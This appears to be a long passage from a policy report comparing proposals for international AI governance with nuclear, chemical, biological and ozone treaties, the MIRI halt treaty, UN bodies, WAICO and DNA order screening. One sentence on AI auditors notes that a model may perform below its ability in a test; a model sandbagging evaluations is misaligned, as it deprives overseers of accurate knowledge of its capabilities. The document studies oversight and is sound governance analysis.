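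If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 107 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken it, or the gap may be a measurement error. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. They also make it harder to swap real fuel for dummy fuel or borrow material from another site for an inspection.

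The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, the figure counts only uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. It is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

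The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take seven to ten days, and pure compounds of either would take a few weeks. Spent fuel would take one to three months, and low enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran. Even an inspection that met this target could come too late if the uranium was already metal.

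Some critics think the thresholds are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their present level, or 1 kg for plutonium. Large plants would struggle to meet even the present standard through bookkeeping alone. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent measurements.

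For decades the IAEA mostly checked material that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can also look for undeclared work. Suleyman and Bhaskar's AI Audit Authority would start roughly where the IAEA was before 1991. It could examine the models that companies showed it, but would have little chance of finding one a government was training in secret.

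### What happens after a finding

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who takes it to a board of 35 states. The board can call on the state to correct the violation, withdraw the agency's technical help and report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

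Iran's case shows how slow this can be. From 2019 the IAEA pressed Iran to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material at several places. In June 2025 it concluded that three of them had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that the board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it time to choose a different path, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

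Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran suspended cooperation and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the American strikes it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). Inspectors no longer know where that uranium is, and it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

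On 9 September 2026, 15 months after its finding, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any response. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the sites impossible, while Western governments cite the director general's view that no technical obstacle remains. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the following quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

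The inspectors found the evidence and refused to accept poor explanations, but governments responded weakly to the finding. The Security Council can be effective when its permanent members agree, as they did after an earlier report on Iran in 2006, when it imposed several rounds of sanctions. But an AI authority that relied on the Council would be in a worse position than the IAEA, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have vetoes.

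The IAEA also does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their bombs, and those states choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI authority couldn't make the same exception, because the leading AI powers are the ones it would most need to inspect. Its work would be more like that of the American and Soviet inspectors who checked each other's missiles.

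The United States and Russia, the two countries with the most experience of inspecting each other, have stopped this kind of inspection for now, before anyone could adapt their methods to AI. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

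### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, required its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them with OPCW inspectors present. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The process took 26 years instead of the ten that the convention originally allowed.

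A state can destroy every weapon it declares and still have others. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the OPCW never accepted the Assad government's declaration as complete. Its investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a very mild penalty for gassing civilians. Russia had used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures.

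The OPCW's work with industry is more relevant to AI. Many ordinary chemicals can also go into a weapon, so inspectors visit a sample of commercial plants each year. Under managed access, a company can cover equipment or papers that inspectors don't need to see. The secure enclave in the Google DeepMind audit served a similar purpose. The OPCW's record suggests that thousands of companies can tolerate such arrangements.

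A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accuses a rival and finds nothing may look foolish, and the rival may demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty would probably need routine visits as well as challenge inspections, so that asking to see a data centre didn't amount to an accusation.

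The OPCW also shows how long it takes to update a list of dangerous things. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Novichoks were not on the convention's list of chemicals that members must declare. Members agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That was quick by diplomatic standards, but AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

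The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has never had a verification system. Members are supposed to send in yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't. The convention's support office has about four staff, while the OPCW has several hundred. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the convention.

In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose biotechnology companies' secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a few cells, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. States set up a new working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, but it had not agreed on a verification system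 by the end of 2025.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members have no trusted way to settle an accusation. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine, and asked the UN Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. Most governments thought the claim was false, but there were no inspectors to go and show this.

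AI models are more like pathogens than uranium, because the dangerous part is easy to copy, takes up almost no space and has many legitimate uses. Training a frontier model still needs equipment that is hard to hide, which is the best reason to expect verification to work better for AI than for pathogens.

### Trade and money under the Montreal Protocol

The countries in the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-damaging substances it controls, according to the United Nations. They did this without international inspectors. Members agreed not to trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer members got about ten extra years to comply, and a fund to help pay for new equipment. Governments agreed to a fund budget of $965 million for 2024–26.

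The treaty also has a fast way to change its rules. If a chemical is already on the list, two-thirds of the members can vote to phase it out sooner, as long as they include a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The new timetable binds every member after six months, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each government has to ratify. An AI treaty could likewise use a quick vote to lower a training limit and require ratification for a new kind of control.

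Scientists can also detect violations from a great distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. A secret AI training run leaves no such evidence in the air, and its electricity use and heat look much like those of any other large data centre.

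The biggest difference is that industry found substitutes for most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. Someone who bought a new refrigerator had no reason to prefer the old coolant. A company that can't train a more capable AI model has no equally profitable alternative, and a government that wants such a model for its army has no substitute either. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely more on its trade rules and fund than the ozone treaty did.

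### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

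Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls. This would have left the Americans without bombs or any way to know whether Moscow was building one. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had several. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

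The timing was unusually good in some respects, because the war had just shown what the bomb could do, few countries had nuclear facilities, and leaders were willing to consider ideas that would normally have seemed extreme. But the United States was far ahead, and Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

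By 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, five states had nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep them. Waiting made an agreement possible but also much less ambitious. Waiting could do more harm with AI, because nobody can recall a published model, whereas the nuclear powers could still guard their bombs.

Washington and Beijing could easily repeat the quarrel over who goes first. The United States might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it relaxes its chip controls, while China might want the controls relaxed first. They could avoid this by trading concessions in small steps. If each government opened one data centre at a time, and the United States approved a batch of chips after each successful inspection, neither would lose much if the other stopped halfway. This is slower than a single comprehensive deal, but each side needs much less trust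 to begin.

### What can carry over to AI

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier training depends on huge, expensive and visible facilities, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. He also finds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The nuclear goods on international export lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

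Belfield would use this to build two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether states met them and help more countries benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow advanced chips to go only to states the agency had certified. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a register, and later check at random that chips were where their owners said. This combines the IAEA's record-keeping with the Montreal Protocol's pressure on non-members, and it gives states a much better reason to join than Suleyman's designs do.

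He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made big data centres less important. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs shows that part of this has already happened. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but any equivalent figure for computing would have to keep falling.

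Finished models are even harder to control. Counting every chip in a country doesn't show how many copies of a model are there, or whether someone has stolen one and taken it abroad. A register of chips could limit how many copies someone runs at once, which might matter for a large cyberattack, but it would do little to stop one person from using a single copy to help make a pathogen.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". Critics say the IAEA itself has trouble with enforcement, and that software is harder to monitor than solid material. They add that AI changes faster than institutions do, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The comparison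 between chips and uranium is limited too, because chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect.

Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz cites, is more hopeful. He studied the record of nuclear verification and thinks the problems of verification for AI could be reduced to a level that inspectors have handled before. This would require governments to concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. His argument applies much better to large training runs than to stolen or published models.

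Hatz thinks the critics miss much of the value of the nuclear comparison. Nuclear history offers theories of deterrence and stability, shows the danger of plans that lock in one country's lead, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, even if AI is not much like a bomb. Her defence of studying nuclear history is fair, but in making it she concedes most of what the critics say about copying nuclear institutions. Diplomats who have to write an inspection clause need methods that will work on AI, and the OPCW's visits to chemical companies may be a better guide than the IAEA's measurements of plutonium.

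### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of superintelligence, think that arms control is the right model and that audits alone would be far too weak. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

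An audit can't solve that problem, because if no one knows how to build a safe superintelligence, an honest auditor could only report that every attempt was dangerous. Scher and colleagues also want to stop AI development well before the danger point, because researchers can't reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else.

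The proposed limits depend on the number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed freely |

Some models already available in 2025 took more computation to train than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

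To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to carry out 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks for 10^22. A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore train modest models but would need years to exceed the main limit.

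Better algorithms would gradually undermine this arrangement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers would not need permission to train it. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same drop would take about two and a half years. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable or help developers train models on scattered or ordinary computers.

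The research ban is the hardest part to verify because ideas are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues hope that inspectors could still verify it, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper from MIRI's technical governance team, concentrates on this problem but leaves open which research to ban. Tracking human experts will reveal less if AI systems take over more of the research.

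*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns a similar plan into legal articles. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared sites. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The head of the new agency could lower a training limit at once if delay would be dangerous, whereas adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list took 27 months. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it.

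Challenge inspections would be easier to block than they are under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A majority of the council would have to approve each one, whereas the OPCW inspects unless three-quarters of its council objects. A suspected country with enough allies on the council could keep inspectors out without needing a veto.

The two versions of the plan also differ over who is in charge. The annotated draft has a council of 15 states with one vote each, so others could outvote the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept that. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only those two. This is more realistic, but the council could hardly punish either member. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the threat to abandon the treaty.

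If sanctions and other pressure failed, the annotated draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" against a country if it had credible evidence that the country was working towards superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centres. The council would review an attack, but the member could act before the review. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its larger groups of chips, and could still be attacked.

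Supporters can argue that no weaker penalty would stop a state that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world. But a country that had misread the evidence could start a war, possibly between nuclear powers. Iran's missing uranium also suggests that bombing a site may leave inspectors knowing less than before. A government that feared an attack on its data centre could copy the model elsewhere first, which is far easier than moving 440 kg of uranium.

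### Audits or arms control

Audits could begin much sooner than a treaty to halt AI. Willing companies already admit outside testers, and an international authority could start with public information. A treaty would need years of talks unless a crisis frightened governments into hurrying. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Once in force, however, the MIRI treaty could allow a faster response than an audit authority, which would have to persuade others to act on its findings.

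The treaty would also intrude much further into companies' and individuals' work. Auditors would examine selected models and company records. Inspectors would be stationed permanently at data centres, and under the annotated draft they could also track researchers' jobs and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan could leak sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse, but argue that a race would be worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

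Governments are much more likely to adopt audits than a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and Trump's opposition to "robust regulation" suggests little has changed in Washington. But audits are easier to accept partly because they demand less. If superintelligence is only a few years away and as dangerous as MIRI thinks, a government could adopt every audit Suleyman proposes and still be unprepared. If the danger is smaller or more distant, a halt lasting decades would give up many medical and scientific benefits for little gain.

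Governments don't have to settle that dispute before they start. Scher and colleagues suggest a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, which overlap with what an audit authority would do. A register of advanced chips would be the most useful early step. Auditors could use it to identify which developers to watch, and a later treaty could not work without it. Each year of unregistered sales makes the register harder to compile, because inspectors would have to find the old chips as well as count the new ones.

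## Whether any existing AI or biotechnology body fills the role

Several international bodies already deal with AI or synthetic biology, so governments would not have to start from nothing. Containing a dangerous technology requires establishing the facts, auditing developers and suppliers, setting rules, enforcing them, and responding to emergencies. The existing bodies are good at establishing facts but much weaker at the other four tasks.

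### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is close to the scientific body that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Their terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). China and Russia voted in favour.

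The panel has worked much faster than the IPCC. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including security and child safety. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said in the announcement (United Nations, 2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The announcement doesn't give the panel's budget or staff numbers.

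The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Members document what scientists agree and disagree about, and leave governments to decide what to do. They can't demand access to an unreleased model or a company's safety records, so a developer can keep a dangerous result secret from them. The founding resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI.

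The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service puts the number at more than 170.

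With so many participants, the Dialogue is better for hearing views than for negotiating. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken almost fourteen hours. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its chairs. Its recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. Progress on these subjects, though important, would do little to stop the release of a dangerous model.

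### The network of government institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

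The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no treaty behind it and no power to inspect anyone. Its members compare methods and publish advice. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is mainly for independent testers. It covers how to choose tests, keep records, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

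Two governments can't negotiate over test results unless they measure the same thing. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 10% success rate, while one who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). A diplomat who compared the two reports could easily think that one country's model was far more dangerous than the other's.

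The institutes have also discussed how much to reveal about their testing. Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on biological weapons. An international audit authority would need a similar rule, because its reports could otherwise spread dangerous knowledge.

The network's main weakness is that China isn't a member. Members can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but they have no agreed way to examine unreleased ones. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the American testing centre, said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but it makes the network less plausible as a neutral judge between the US and China.

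### The summits since Bletchley Park

The AI summits have brought leaders and companies together more visibly than the network has. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones were held in South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff, and each host largely sets the agenda.

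The Seoul summit produced the pledge most relevant to containment. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the pledge gives no outsider the power to check them or punish a breach.

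The summits have also helped to establish facts. After Bletchley, governments supported the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which was first published in January 2025. His group had already done much of the same kind of work as the UN's later panel, which the UN describes as the first global scientific body on AI.

Safety has become less prominent at the AI summits since the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley. Paris held an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which focused on inclusive and sustainable AI. A broader agenda attracts countries whose main concern is access to the technology, but leaves less time to discuss loss of control and biological weapons.

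Other diplomatic meetings now deal with some of the same issues. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes talks that France hosted in 2026 on supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. An agreement to share that information could be very useful, but while the two leading AI powers attend different meetings, each may miss the other's warnings.

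### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the summit hosts by founding a permanent organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports.

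Beijing mainly argues that poorer countries need a share in AI and a say over its rules. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports Li's warning that AI could become the "monopoly" of a few, and says WAICO would offer training, research partnerships and open-source models. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's open approach with American export controls on chips and models.

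Garcia's account of countries without reliable electricity, let alone supercomputers, shows why they would welcome an offer of training and models. But China's claim to be the open alternative has been harder to accept since October 2026, when its commerce ministry drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies.

American officials have two main objections to this kind of organisation. The White House complained in its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's proposal, that Chinese companies were using international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Both objections apply to international AI governance in general, but more strongly to an organisation that China founded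 and hosts.

The worry about influence is reasonable, because a host government can affect whom an organisation hires and what it discusses. It would be more persuasive if the United States offered developing countries an alternative with comparable access to models and a vote on the rules. Kratsios's objection is much broader and would rule out Suleyman's stability board as well as WAICO.

WAICO's powers matter more for containment than its location. The Chinese ministry's announcement says the organisation will promote cooperation and keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. It doesn't mention inspections, binding limits, emergency powers, a budget or staff. So far, WAICO looks most like the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described, a body that spreads the benefits of AI. Suleyman's designs include no such body, so WAICO could fill a gap by giving countries a reason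 to join a wider system. But it could speed up the spread of dangerous open-weight models if it shared them untested.

### How DNA suppliers screen their orders

In synthetic biology, companies and non-profit groups have built a safeguard without a treaty. Scientists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company that makes it. Responsible companies check both the sequence and the customer before they fill the order.

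The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, provides free software for checking sequences. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, explain how it works:

1. The software compares the order with a database of sequences known to contribute to disease or poisoning. It uses statistical models to recognise natural and engineered variants too.
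2. It finds the organism whose DNA or proteins are most similar to the order. If this is a virus on an official control list, the software flags the order.
3. If the best match is another controlled organism, such as a bacterium, the software clears genes known to be harmless, including those that many ordinary bacteria need to live.

Some sequences from controlled organisms are not known to be either harmful or harmless, and the company has to decide whether to investigate them.

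Screening the customer is harder to automate. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four policies from 2024 and found broad agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If a customer orders a sequence of concern, the supplier should also check that the customer belongs to a legitimate institution and has a good reason to want it. If the customer is a reseller, the supplier should ask for assurance that the reseller checks the final user.

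A rough example shows why both checks matter. Suppose a company receives 100,000 DNA orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software catches that order but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its staff must then find the malicious order among about 1,000 false alarms. They can't settle most of these cases from the sequences alone, because a vaccine researcher may need the same DNA as a criminal.

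Carter and colleagues, two of whom work for IBBIS, report that many customers write only "research purposes" when asked what an order is for. They also warn against treating Western practices as proof of honesty. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, researchers at established universities often use personal email addresses, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal biosafety approval process. IBBIS's forms therefore accept several kinds of evidence, such as publications, grants and government permits.

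Cost is another obstacle. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* calls it a major barrier to wider adoption and cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy. That is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic, but suppliers that skip the check can still charge less.

### What IBBIS can and cannot do

IBBIS opened in Geneva in February 2024, after an international working group had called for a body to maintain screening software and promote common standards. It also leads a consortium on screening standards. Its software is open to inspection and runs on a supplier's own computers, so companies don't have to send customers' secrets abroad. Wheeler and colleagues explain that foreigners found earlier American tools harder to trust because they came from projects with close ties to defence and intelligence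 agencies. AI diplomats could follow IBBIS's example by offering rivals a shared testing tool that each could inspect and run in its own country.

To be trusted internationally, though, the software flags only sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, since countries agree about those. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse. IBBIS can help willing suppliers, but it has no legal power to make careless ones use the software.

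Governments are starting to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require people and institutions receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, including by trying to defeat them. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which will have to refuse any job that an approved system hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

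The U.S. DNA screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, but doesn't cover private buyers who receive no federal research money, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The organisation, which led development of the Geneva software, wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers. Two bipartisan bills could do this.

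The European Commission proposed binding screening duties in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe estimate that mandatory screening would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent, compared with €193 million a year for voluntary measures. The figures depend on uncertain assumptions about rare disasters, but the large difference is plausible because a determined buyer will look for the supplier with the weakest checks.

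National rules can also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the economic incentive of access to the American market may do more to spread screening than multilateral diplomacy does. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will have a strong reason to obtain certification. This helps containment but somewhat weakens the case for techno-diplomacy, though diplomats would still have to deal with suppliers that don't need American customers.

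If screening fails and an outbreak begins, the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency, send experts and release emergency money. It has far more experience handling crises than any AI body, but it can't order a DNA company to stop trading or a government to let WHO experts in. The United States, which has a large share of the world's biotechnology industry, left the organisation in January 2026.

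### One body for every dangerous technology?

Suleyman and Bhaskar call for a new global institution for technology as a whole. The best argument for a single body is that different crises need many of the same skills. Whether malware has shut down hospitals or an engineered virus is spreading, someone has to answer the phone at night, reach officials in dozens of countries, hire aircraft and pay for supplies. One team that practised all year would probably do this better than two small teams that each faced a real emergency once a decade.

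AI and biotechnology also overlap. Peresson and Stadler warn that AI tools could help design new proteins that existing DNA screening would miss. An AI laboratory that noticed this ability in a model might not know how DNA suppliers screen orders, and the suppliers might not know that the model existed. A joint body could bring the two groups of experts together.

However, AI auditors and DNA inspectors do very different daily work. An AI auditor examines chips, software and training records, and needs engineers who can tell when a model is performing below its ability in a test. A DNA inspector sends test orders to suppliers and needs biologists who can recognise a dangerous gene. The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies in two countries, whereas the main industry group for DNA suppliers has members based in seven. A single set of inspectors would gain little from learning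 both jobs.

A joint body could also let disputes over one technology disrupt work on the other. The United States voted against the UN's AI panel and, nine months later, introduced its strongest policy yet on DNA screening. If one treaty covered both technologies, American opposition to global AI governance could easily keep the country out of a DNA screening agreement it might otherwise accept.

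Separate specialists can still share a crisis team. In 2013, the UN investigated chemical attacks in Syria with a team of OPCW inspectors and WHO medical experts. Another model is the American standards agency, which runs the national AI testing centre and will also test DNA screening systems, with different experts for each. The book proposes a single institution, which makes sense for emergencies but not for inspections. Governments would probably do best with separate inspection bodies for AI and biotechnology, and one small emergency office that both could call on.

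### A UN platform for AI

Others think the existing AI bodies are already too scattered. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single platform under the UN. The report is dated November 2025 and was posted as a research paper a year later. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event. The contributors include academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil and staff from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but the writing group came from institutions in Beijing.

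The General Assembly would give the platform its mandate. It would coordinate the UN agencies that now deal separately with AI ethics, technical standards and human rights, and would gradually gain powers of oversight through international conventions. Zeng and colleagues borrow from several existing systems:

| Problem | Proposed arrangement | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Governments disagree about risks | A shared scale for classifying them | The international scale for nuclear incidents |
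| Nobody knows whether states keep their promises | Regular public reviews | Reviews by the IAEA and the World Trade Organization |
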